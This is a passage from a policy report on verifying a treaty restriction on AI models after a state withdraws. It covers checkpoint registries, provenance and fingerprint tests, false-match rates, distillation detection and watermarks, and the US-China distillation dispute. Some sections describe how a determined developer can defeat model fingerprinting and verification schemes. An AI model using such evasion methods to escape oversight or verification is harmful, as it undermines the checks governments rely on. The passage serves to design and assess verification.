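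That duty would need changes to support a post-exit restriction. The agency receives checkpoints only if it asks, and it can't know which member will leave, so it would have to request the final model every time. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need no report, so the agency would have no record of a version of Model M that State A had fine-tuned on a billion tokens. State A would have needed an exemption to train the original Model M, and that exemption would have to include the same duty to deposit checkpoints.

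With a deposited copy, examiners could run any test on Model M, including tests invented after State A left. They could also repeat a disputed test in front of both sides without State A's help.

The drawback is the risk of theft. The final checkpoints of 200 models the size of Model M would take up 400 terabytes, which fits in a single cabinet of drives. A thief could take every member's best models at once and publish them, so a government might reasonably refuse to take part. The treaty body could encrypt the deposits and divide the key among several governments, so that no single one could open them. Leaving the sealed copy on State A's territory would reassure State A more, but State A could keep it when it left the treaty.

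The registry could also store a fingerprint, a small set of measurements taken from the model, instead of the weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the storage needed for Kimi K2, which, like Model M, has about a trillion parameters. Comparing weights directly takes about 4 terabytes, while the paper's own fingerprint, TrFP, takes about 0.14 megabytes. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) sketches a cryptographic proof that a fingerprint came from a particular set of private weights. This might let State A register Model M without depositing its weights, but the proposal is so far theoretical.

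A stored fingerprint works only with the test it was made for. If State A learned to defeat that test, the treaty body couldn't calculate a different fingerprint without the weights. The safest arrangement is probably to use fingerprints for routine checks and keep encrypted checkpoints for disputes.

### Undeclared models

These records do not help identify a model that State A trained in secret while it was a member. The model clause covers such a model, but the registry would contain nothing to compare it with.

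Part of the answer is to verify the runs that State A does declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a check in which inspectors choose random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training between them. If the declaration is accurate, they should arrive at the second checkpoint. Suppose State A divides Model M's training into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 60 segments at random, the chance that they miss every false one is less than 5%.

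This would take a lot of computation and storage. Sixty segments are 6% of the run, or 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is more than half of the estimate for the whole training of DeepSeek-R1. State A would also have to store at least 2 petabytes of checkpoints. Shorter segments would reduce the computation but increase the storage. Inspectors would also have to examine the code, because a dishonest developer could submit a "training" program that copies in weights prepared elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that this kind of trick would be easier to find than hidden flaws in software generally.

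Checking a declared training run doesn't rule out an undeclared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats two further tasks separately: locating a country's AI chips, and verifying that the known chips aren't carrying out a large training run. The second check would miss a secret data centre, so its reliability depends on how complete the inventory of chips is.

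*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests tracing publicly available models back to the training runs that produced them. It assumes that data centres have security hardware that produces trustworthy records of what the chips have done. If inspectors could match every public model to a recorded run, a large secret run would be unlikely. This would catch a state that trained a model secretly and then released it, but not if State A kept the model inside a military laboratory, which the remaining parties would probably worry about most.

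When a model appears soon after a state leaves, the timing can be some evidence that the model was not trained entirely after exit. If State A has 16,000 H100 chips running at about 40% of their peak speed, which is typical for large training runs, it needs about ten weeks to use 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If a model trained with that much compute appears ten days after State A leaves, State A must have started the training earlier or obtained the model elsewhere. After about ten weeks, State A could have done all the training since leaving, so the timing is no longer evidence. To cover a longer period, the treaty could presume that any large model State A uses within, say, a year of its exit is covered, unless State A produces the training records. State A would have to accept that presumption when it joined.

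### Tests on the weights

A provenance test gives the strongest evidence when examiners have both models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that gives an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models were unrelated.

Their test relies on the order of a model's hidden units, small components that respond to different patterns in the text. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and their order is arbitrary because training starts from random numbers. If two developers train models separately, there is no particular reason for unit 1 in the first to resemble unit 1 in the second. Fine-tuning slightly changes what a unit does but leaves it in its place.

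The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, then checks whether the pairs follow the original order. A layer with only ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and two unrelated models would match in exactly the right order in only one of them. With thousands of units and dozens of layers, a coincidental match is too unlikely to matter.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. For the related pairs they list in detail, the p-values were too small for their software to represent. The test still worked on Llemma, a mathematics model made by training an existing model on a further 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

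The exact test works only if both models have the same architecture and nobody has rearranged the weights to hide their origin. A second test in the same paper doesn't require either condition, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make a smaller, pruned model. Its result isn't guaranteed to be a valid p-value, although it behaved like one across 141 unrelated pairs. Both tests classify a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher, because the student started from its own random weights.

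If the treaty body had obtained the weights of a derivative of Model M, this would be very good evidence. The largest models in the study had 70 billion parameters, a fourteenth as many as Model M, but there is no obvious reason for the method to work less well with more units to compare.

### Tests on internal representations

When a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. These internal representations reflect the information the model has extracted from the text so far. Examiners can record them only if they can run the model themselves or watch someone else run it, so tests on these representations need almost as much access as tests on the weights.

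Comparing the representations directly is unreliable, since separately trained models often learn to represent text in similar ways, probably because their developers use similar data. Tang and colleagues applied three older tests of this kind to 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. All three tests identified every related pair, but one also classified every unrelated pair as related, and even the best correctly classified only 28.6% of the unrelated pairs.

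TrFP instead measures how the representation changes from layer to layer. For each of 200 test passages, it records how much each layer alters the representation, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the representation has moved from its starting point. With the same threshold as the older tests, 0.5, it classified all 770 pairs correctly. Related pairs averaged a similarity of 0.89, and unrelated pairs 0.25. Similarity also stayed well above the threshold after pruning and merging.

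Xu and Sheng use a narrower signal, the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests. This "refusal vector" captures how the model distinguishes requests it should refuse. Comparing these vectors matched all 76 derivatives in their main test to the correct one of six model families, while the vectors of separately trained models had almost no similarity.

This test would be a poor choice for Model M, because State A has an obvious reason to remove the model's refusals. In two models whose refusals had been removed, the similarity fell to about 0.5, still clearly above the level for unrelated models, which stayed below 0.1. Pruning lowered the similarity further. One pruned model had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other descendants of the same original, not far above the cut-off of 0.2 that Xu and Sheng suggest.

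### Tests on answers alone

If State A offers its new model only through a chatbot or a programming interface, examiners have to base their tests on its answers. Some interfaces also report the probability of each token, which makes the tests more accurate.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which uses about 300 specially constructed prompts. Each prompt makes the original model slightly more likely to start its reply with one particular word than with another. A fine-tuned or quantized version should keep most of these tendencies, while an unrelated model should have different ones. The examiners need full access to the original model to construct the prompts, which is another reason to do so before State A leaves.

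Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on nearly 700 derivatives of five published models. Using text alone, it identified between 81% and 98% of them, depending on the original model and the type of change, with false-alarm rates of 1.5% or less. Examiners have to send each prompt about 100 times to estimate the model's preference, which takes about 30,000 requests in all. The derivatives it missed had often become much worse at ordinary tasks.

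*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another using 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong. Shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared correct answers, because any good model will choose the right answer. The evidence is stronger if an unrelated model doesn't make the same mistakes. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model from the same company did so on 10.

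With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma identified 86 of 98 related pairs, while LLMPrint, which had done very well in its own study, identified 7. Formatting probably explains much of the difference, because half of the comparisons used a fingerprint made from plain text, although many of the suspect models received their questions in a chat format. But LLMPrint found only 14% of the derivatives even when both sides used the chat format. A treaty body should therefore be wary of accuracy figures from a test's own developers and should commission trials on models like those it expects to examine.

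Similar training data can also produce a false match. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the tokens that 32 models predicted as most likely to follow the openings of 250 sentences. Models that shared training data but no weights had an average similarity of 0.48, while models fine-tuned from a known original had an average similarity to it of only 0.39. Each average comes from just three pairs, but a second set of models gave nearly the same result for shared data. If State B trained its own model on the same public text as Model M, a test like this might rate that model as more similar to Model M than a real descendant is.

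Wu and colleagues also tested whether their method could identify the parent of each of five fine-tuned models from 33 candidates. It ranked the true parent first once and second four times. They recommend using the method to narrow down candidates, which seems right.

### Recording the order of the training data

One test of a model's answers avoids the problem of shared data. The test, described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), relies on models memorising text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle the data at random, so another model trained on the same text in a different order should not show the same pattern.

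The examiner samples passages from Model M's training data and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. If the probabilities tend to be higher for passages that came later in Model M's training, the suspect descends from Model M. The effect is tiny, so the examiner needs many passages, but random shuffling lets the examiner calculate an exact p-value.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was 10<sup>-8</sup> (1 in 100 million) or lower in all but six cases. They sent each model between 100,000 and 5 million tokens. The test also worked when the models returned only text. The three weakest results came from models that had become noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

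A registry would need little storage for this test. A million passages of 64 tokens each, the largest sample in most of these experiments, would take up a few hundred megabytes and contain about 0.001% of Model M's training data. State A might object to revealing even that much, so the sample could be limited to public documents, such as Wikipedia articles, and their positions in the training order.

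Before State A left, the treaty body could also check the record by running the test on Model M itself. If State A had submitted a false order, the pattern would be missing. The same method exposed an error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. Its developers said they had trained it on a dataset without duplicates, but the test gave overwhelming evidence (a p-value of 10<sup>-60</sup>) that they had used the version with duplicates.

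### What an uncooperative state would reveal

The choice of test would depend mostly on what State A did with the suspect model:

| State A's use of the model | What examiners could obtain | Tests they could run |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | The complete file | All of them |
| Sells the weights privately | The file, if a buyer or informant passes it on | All of them, if they get the file |
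| Offers a public chatbot or interface | Text and sometimes probabilities | Tests on answers |
| Runs it on a closed government network | Nothing without an inspection | None |

The tests are therefore most useful for enforcing a ban on publication or sale, and nearly useless against secret deployment. A right of inspection that survives withdrawal would help detect secret deployment, but State A could refuse to honour it or show the inspectors a different model. The treaty could at least allow the remaining parties to draw conclusions from a refusal.

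State A may also try to defeat the tests. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes and found that a determined host could completely defeat all of them while keeping the model useful.

Some newer tests are harder to evade if the questions stay secret. Tang and colleagues trained two small models to evade TrFP. When they knew the method but not the secret passages, they couldn't push the similarity below the threshold, and stronger attempts damaged the models. They could suppress the match on passages they knew. Hu and colleagues report the same pattern for LLMPrint. A government with good engineers and several months could attempt much more than either experiment did. Zhang and colleagues did not test Stemma against deliberate evasion.

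The registry should therefore hold several sets of secret questions for each model and use a new set for each dispute. State A must not see the set before the test, but it would have to see it afterwards to contest the result.

### A million comparisons

Even a small error rate produces many false matches when the treaty body searches widely. If the registry contains 200 models and the treaty body compares each with 5,000 models published online, it makes a million comparisons. A test that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 unrelated pairs would then produce about 1,000 false matches.

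Now suppose that 50 of the 5,000 models descend from a model in the registry, and that the test finds 46 of them. The treaty body would have about 1,046 matches, and fewer than 1 in 20 would be correct. If it accused the developer of every matching model, nearly all the accusations would be false.

*Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a trial of a test that uses only models' answers. The test falsely matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs of models and missed 14 of 160 related pairs.

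| Rate of false matches | Source of the rate | False matches in a million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | The setting Zhang and colleagues used for Stemma | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | The example above | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2,400 | The trial in *Witness Overlap* | About 420 |
| 1 in 100 million | An exact test with a threshold of 10<sup>-8</sup> | 0.01 |

The third figure is based on a single false match, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 2,300. TrFP made no mistakes on 672 unrelated pairs, but its false-match rate is also uncertain. A test that wrongly matched 1 in 220 unrelated pairs would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on a sample that size. In the search, that test would produce some 4,500 false matches.

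Comparing a suspect model with all the candidate ancestors at once works better than comparing each pair separately. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests whether any candidate is unusually close to the suspect compared with the rest. If one is, the method sets it aside and repeats the test until none stands out. This suits a chain such as Model M, M1 and M2, or a merge, where a model has more than one ancestor. In a trial with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of cases and set aside 2.1 models on average.

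Qiu and colleagues tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters. Their guarantee mainly limits the risk of missing an ancestor, and at the 5% setting they used, the method could still flag about 250 of 5,000 unrelated models. They see it as a first stage before expert examination, and a treaty body should use it the same way.

Checking a new model against only one state's registered models reduces the problem much more. If State A had registered 12 models and then released a suspicious new one, the treaty body would need only 12 comparisons. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per comparison, the chance of any false match would be about 1.2%.

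### The standard of proof

A match from a wide search should justify only a request for information. The treaty body could ask which model the developer started from and request its training records, without suggesting a breach. This would probably resolve most false matches, as long as developers had kept their records.

The treaty body should require much stronger evidence to find that State A had broken the survival clause. A reasonable technical standard would be an exact test with a p-value below 10<sup>-8</sup>. At that threshold, about 1 in 100 searches of a million comparisons each would produce a false match. The weight test and the data-order test can both meet this standard, but the other tests on answers can't, because nobody has tried them on enough unrelated pairs of models to show such a low error rate.

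Two weaker tests can agree because both mistake shared training data for shared descent. If their errors were independent, two tests that each wrongly match 1 in 1,000 pairs would both be wrong about only one pair in a million, but a shared flaw would make this more frequent. The comparisons should therefore include models trained on data similar to Model M's, and the examiners should not know which model is which. A second laboratory, chosen with State A's agreement if possible, should repeat the test.

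The treaty body would also need evidence besides the test. Zhang and colleagues warn that Stemma's scores should never be the only basis for enforcement, and recommend considering them alongside licences and development records. For Model M, other evidence might include a contract of sale, a witness from State A's laboratory, or chip records showing that State A had no time to train a new model. A small p-value shows that two models share an origin, but not who made the derivative or when. If a thief had published Model M before State A left, a third party could have built the suspect model without State A's involvement.

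The proof required should rise with the consequences. If the remaining parties only want State A to answer questions, a good match between the models' answers may be enough. Before they suspend trade or other obligations, they should have an exact test on weights or training order, a successful repetition, and some independent evidence of what State A did. A failed match should never clear a model, because the trial in *Witness Overlap* missed about 1 in 11 real descendants even though nobody was reported to be hiding them.

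## Distillation: passing on abilities without copying weights

State A could pass on much of what Model M can do by training another model, the student, on Model M's answers. The student would not be a derivative under the model clause, and provenance tests on weights would not link it to Model M.

### How a student learns from a teacher

State A writes a list of prompts, perhaps 50 million questions in chemistry, law and programming. It has Model M, the teacher, answer each one and saves the answers. The student then trains on them as it would on any other text. Suppose the next word in a saved answer is "catalyst" and the student gave that word a probability of 2%. The training program adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability, then moves on to the next token. After billions of these steps, the student answers new questions in much the same way as Model M.

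Only text passes from Model M to the student, so the two share no weights, and the student may have fewer layers and a different design. State A can train the student from scratch or start from an earlier model it already had.

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, notes that companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models.

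Toner also stresses that a developer can't use distillation to steal an entire model. Distillation replaces or speeds up some parts of training, mainly by supplying good training data, but the developer still has to do the rest. State A would therefore lose something by selling a student instead of Model M. The buyer might still get most of what it wanted, especially if it only needed the model for one field.

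### What a student costs

Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 100 billion tokens of Model M's answers. At six operations per parameter per token, the training takes

6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>11</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

This is about 1/2,200 of the compute used to train Model M originally. Under the MIRI draft, a member would have to report the run and get approval, because it exceeds 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. But it is less than a fifth of the draft's limit for further training of an existing model, and less than 2% of the limit for a new one. With 50 billion tokens, the run would take 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and need no report.

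Producing the answers takes 11 times as much computation as training the student on them. At 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token, Model M needs 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to write 100 billion tokens. The MIRI draft probably wouldn't count this computation towards its training limits, because writing answers doesn't optimise any parameters.

Training the student would take about 13 days on the 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft would let a departing state keep, but generating the answers would take nearly five months on the same chips. State A would therefore have good reason to generate the answers before it left, while it still had its data centres.

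### New York's distillation provision

New York's legislature tried to regulate distilled models in the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI. The version it passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "frontier model" in two ways. The first definition covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computation to train. The second covered any model distilled from one of those, if training the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

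The wording left several gaps that matter for a treaty. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, so a student model as large as its teacher fell outside the definition. The teacher also had to meet the first definition, so a model distilled from another distilled model was excluded. The law's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company could have distilled one for $6 million without taking on any of those duties.

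The $5 million threshold was also high. At the speed Scher and colleagues estimate for H100s, training the 30-billion-parameter student takes about 5,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $15,000 at $3 an hour. To reach $5 million, a training run would have to use about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than 300 times as much compute. Under the law, only the final training run counted toward the threshold, so the cost of generating the teacher's answers would have been excluded.

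Secondary sources disagree about whether this provision survived. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An article in the National Law Review still lists distilled models as covered, but its writers describe the amendment as not yet enacted. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed distillation.

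The statute shows that Cooley is right. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole 2025 article. In New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a frontier model is a broadly capable model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including later fine-tuning by the developer. The definition doesn't mention distillation, so a student model now counts only if its own training exceeds the threshold.

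The change brought New York into line with California, whose SB 53 had no distillation clause (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). New York's provision lasted just over three months after the governor signed it, so treaty drafters can draw on its wording but have no record of enforcement to study.

### Identifying a student's teacher

A student model learns its teacher's habits as well as its knowledge, including frequent phrases and ways of setting out an argument. Examiners can look for these habits, but any good model can predict a well-written answer fairly well, whoever wrote it. They need a way to distinguish what the student learned from this teacher and what it would have known anyway.

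Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do this by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself, called the reference. For each answer by a possible teacher, they calculate

f = −(ℓ<sub>S</sub> − ℓ<sub>R</sub>)

Here ℓ<sub>S</sub> measures how badly the student predicts the answer (its average negative log-probability per token), and ℓ<sub>R</sub> measures the same for the reference. Suppose the student scores 1.2 on Model M's answers and the reference scores 1.9, so f is 0.7. On the answers of an unrelated Model K, they score 1.6 and 1.8, so f is 0.2. The student has improved more since the earlier version at predicting Model M's answers than Model K's, so Model M is more likely to be the teacher.

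Rawat and colleagues tested the method by distilling three teachers into four small models, using two sets of prompts, which gave 24 students. They kept the 19 that had improved on the original model. The method identified the correct teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Using the student's raw probabilities without the reference identified the teacher for only two. In a separate experiment, the correct teacher ranked first after the student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers.

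The method also worked on seven models that other developers had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It picked R1 out of ten candidates every time, although Rawat and colleagues didn't know the prompts those developers had used. When they hid R1's written reasoning and used only its final answers, the method got none of the seven right. A treaty body with a deposited copy of Model M could avoid this problem by running the copy to generate the reasoning.

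These results answer an easier question than the treaty body would face, because they assume that one of the candidates is the teacher. State A would deny that its new model had any teacher on the list. For this case, Rawat and colleagues measure how far the leading candidate is ahead of the runner-up, and report distillation if the gap is large enough. They ran 76 trials, half of them with the real teacher removed from the list:

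| How they set the threshold | Correct results |
|---|---|
| With other students of the same teachers | 63 of 76 (82.9%) |
| With students of other teachers only | 46 of 76 (60.5%) |

The second figure is not much better than guessing. A stricter version of the test, which also required a statistically significant gap on two separate sets of questions, detected 13 of the 19 students. It never identified the wrong teacher when the real one was familiar, but it did so in 5 of 19 trials when the real one was unfamiliar. A treaty body relying on this test might blame State A for a student of another country's model.

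The treaty body could prepare by training practice students from the deposited copy of Model M, so that Model M would be familiar. It would also need a suitable reference for the suspected student. This is easy to find if State A built the student on a published model, but if that model was private, the examiners would depend on State A to hand over the earlier version.

Rawat and colleagues validated the method only on students that learned from a single teacher in the last stage of training. Developers often use several teachers at different stages, and those teachers may have learned from one another. Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to well-known models of uncertain origin, and called the results a preliminary exploration.

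Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, aim for a p-value, which would suit a legal dispute better. They train two groups of comparison models, called shadow models. One group learns from the teacher's reasoning and the other only from reference answers to the same questions. A suspect is probably a student if it predicts the teacher's reasoning better than the independent group does. The p-value is

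p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of independent shadow models and k is the number that match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect.

With 50 shadow models in each group and 500 questions, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones. But with only 50 independent models, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, even when k is zero. Reaching 1 in 1,000 would take 999 independent models. If each needed as much computation as the 30-billion-parameter student, training them all would take 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, nearly half of what was used to train Model M. The 10<sup>-8</sup> standard that suits a finding of breach would require about 100 million models.

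Besides the cost, Chen and Du acknowledge that their test assumes the auditor has some of the questions the suspect model was trained on, and that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the auditor. They have in mind a company that can look up a customer's queries in its own logs. If State A distilled Model M on its own servers, only State A would have those logs.

### Marks that pass to the student

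The owner of a teacher model can deliberately give it an unusual habit, rather than look for habits it already has. If a student model picks up the habit, this is evidence that some of its training data came from the teacher.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, designed a mark for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts. The owner draws up a secret list of tokens at random and trains three secretly chosen experts to favour them slightly. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to see where those experts would have been active. It then tests whether listed tokens follow those places more often than an unmarked model would have produced them.

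The mark survived distillation into an ordinary model with no experts. The researchers had two marked teachers each continue 40,000 short passages, then trained a separate 8-billion-parameter student on each teacher's output. Their test detected the mark in 79.2% of one student's texts and 81.1% of the other's. It also flagged 1.4% and 1.3% of texts from control students, which were trained on output from unmarked versions of the same teachers.

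*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes PROSE, which marks the structure of a model's conclusions in one subject. For example, the owner trains the model to end its solutions to maths problems with sentences that relate the calculation to the result in one of several secret patterns. The words can vary as long as the relationships between them stay the same. A model counts as marked if more than 22 of 100 answers show a pattern, a threshold meant to limit false positives to 1 in 1,000.

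Sun and colleagues tested whether students would inherit the mark by training each one on 1,000 examples. When 5% of the examples were maths problems, 57 of the student's 100 test answers showed a pattern. When none were, the student didn't inherit the mark. Five other marking methods failed at every proportion. The distillation experiment used only one small model, with 3 billion parameters, but it suggests that an owner would have to mark every subject it wanted to protect, because a mark in maths would reveal nothing about a student that had learned only chemistry.

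Both marks protect a model's owner against outsiders, but the treaty would have to restrain the owner. State A trained Model M, so it has the unmarked weights and could use them to produce unmarked answers. As te Lintelo and colleagues point out, their mark relies on the unmarked version staying private, because anyone with both versions could compare them and find the altered experts.

Marks would therefore work better for a model that State B trained and supplied to State A. State B could mark the model before handing it over and keep the original. Marks could also help State A if it stayed within the treaty's limits and wanted to show that a foreign customer had built a student model without permission.

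### The dispute between the United States and China

The United States and China have argued publicly about distillation since the summer of 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported that Chinese companies were distilling their models. Anthropic gave the most detailed account. According to Toner's summary, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

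Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and US officials accused the company of distilling American models. China's commerce ministry replied, apparently on 27 July, the date of China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry said that the charge had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

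On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation formal in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also said that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

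The ministry called the allegations groundless the next day and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Writing for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li complained that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory makes specific claims, for example that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot include no account records or test results that another government could check.

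One of the specific claims also has inconsistent dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the agencies date R1's release to early 2025. They may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models. Even so, State A's lawyers would emphasize a mistake like this in a dispute over Model M.

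How much the Chinese companies gained is also uncertain. Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation, but thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones. The agencies make a much stronger claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work. The remaining parties could have the same disagreement about State A's next model, since Model M's answers might be one of many things that contributed to it.

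The remaining parties would also find it harder than the United States to gather evidence of distillation. American companies own the teacher models and can see who sends them requests, so their evidence comes largely from their own records. If State A trained a student model on Model M's answers, it would own both models, so the remaining parties would have to find their evidence in the student.

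A treaty could give the remaining parties a stronger legal case in such a dispute. The American companies complain that customers broke their terms of service, which are private contracts and don't bind China. A survival clause that covered student models would bind State A directly. The model clause also requires State A to prevent violations by anyone under its jurisdiction, so the remaining parties wouldn't have to prove that its government knew what a company was doing.

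The United States has been cautious about punishing the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding these firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, before the advisory, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, it had still not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

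Restrictions on access seem to have had more effect. Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October, and a US rule requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad took effect on 19 November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who say that Z.AI's next flagship model is late, partly because safeguards against distillation have improved. The chip rule could delay it further. Z.AI did not immediately comment. If the sources are right, the American companies slowed the development of a student model by limiting access to the teacher models, without having to prove where any finished model came from.

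### Three possible rules

The simplest rule would cover every student of Model M. It would leave State A no room to argue about size or cost, but it would restrict far too much. If Model M had run a public chatbot for three years, people would have posted millions of its answers online, and developers everywhere would have trained on some of them without knowing. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher after 32 examples. Under this rule, a model that had learned 32 answers from Model M would count as a student, even though it would hardly be a threat.

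A second rule would cover only students above a certain size or cost, exempting small products such as a model that summarises medical notes. But New York's $5 million threshold would have exempted the 30-billion-parameter student too, and a threshold low enough to include it would need frequent revision as training got cheaper. Size also doesn't reliably indicate danger, because a small student could specialise in cyberattacks. The amount of Model M's text in the training data would better indicate how much the student learned from Model M, but examiners would need State A's records to determine it.

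Under the third rule, once State A gave notice, it could not use Model M to generate training data for other models. If it sold access to Model M, it would have to stop customers from collecting answers in bulk. The full model clause already has part of this effect because it bans deployment, but a treaty that banned only transfers would have to add the rule.

The table applies each rule to five cases, with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP as the threshold for the second:

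| Case | Every student | Students above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Limits on using Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A trains the 30-billion-parameter student on answers it generates after notice | Covered | Covered | Breach |
| State A does the same for a 3-billion-parameter medical model, with 1 billion tokens | Covered | Free | Breach |
| State A trains the larger student after notice on answers it saved in year four | Covered | Covered | No breach |
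| State A trains a second large student on the first one's answers | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | No breach |
| A company in State B trains a large model on web pages that include some of Model M's answers | Covered | Covered | No breach |

Limits on using Model M are the best starting point because they apply to the state that accepted the treaty, without restricting the company in State B. The remaining parties could check part of State A's compliance by buying access to Model M as ordinary customers and testing whether its safeguards stopped bulk collection of its outputs. They could not do this on a closed government network, where State A could generate as much training data as it liked.

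State A would object to the second case because its hospitals would lose a harmless product. The drafters could let the treaty body approve small student models for named purposes, as long as State A declared the training data.

### Answers saved before exit

If the limits covered only answers generated after notice, State A could save a large stock of answers before giving notice. At about four bytes per token, 100 billion tokens take up 400 gigabytes, a fifth of the size of Model M's weights. State A could keep the text on a portable drive and train the student years later without running Model M again. A duty to delete the text would be as hard to verify as a duty to delete the weights.

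The clause should therefore forbid State A from training on Model M's answers after it gives notice, regardless of when it generated them. It would need an exception for text that was already public, since nobody can remove a chatbot's answers from the web. But State A could abuse that exception by publishing all 100 billion tokens the day before it gave notice, so the drafters could limit it to text that had been public for at least a year.

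State A could also finish the student before giving notice. If the treaty required a licence only for much larger training runs, the student would not be a covered model, and State A could sell it on the day it left. To prevent this, the treaty could require members to declare in the registry any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and name the models whose answers they used as training data. The survival clause would then cover every model that State A had declared, or should have declared, as a student of Model M.

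### Students of students

New York's 2025 text covered only the first generation of students. A treaty with the same limit would not cover a second student trained on the first one's output, so State A could easily evade it. Generating another 100 billion tokens with the first student would take 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and training a second student of the same size on them would take 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Both steps together would take about two and a half weeks on 16 H100s. The second student would probably be a little worse than the first.

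Covering every later generation would close this gap but bring back the first rule's problem. Developers learn from one another's models so often that, after a few years, a large share of the world's models might count as descendants of Model M.

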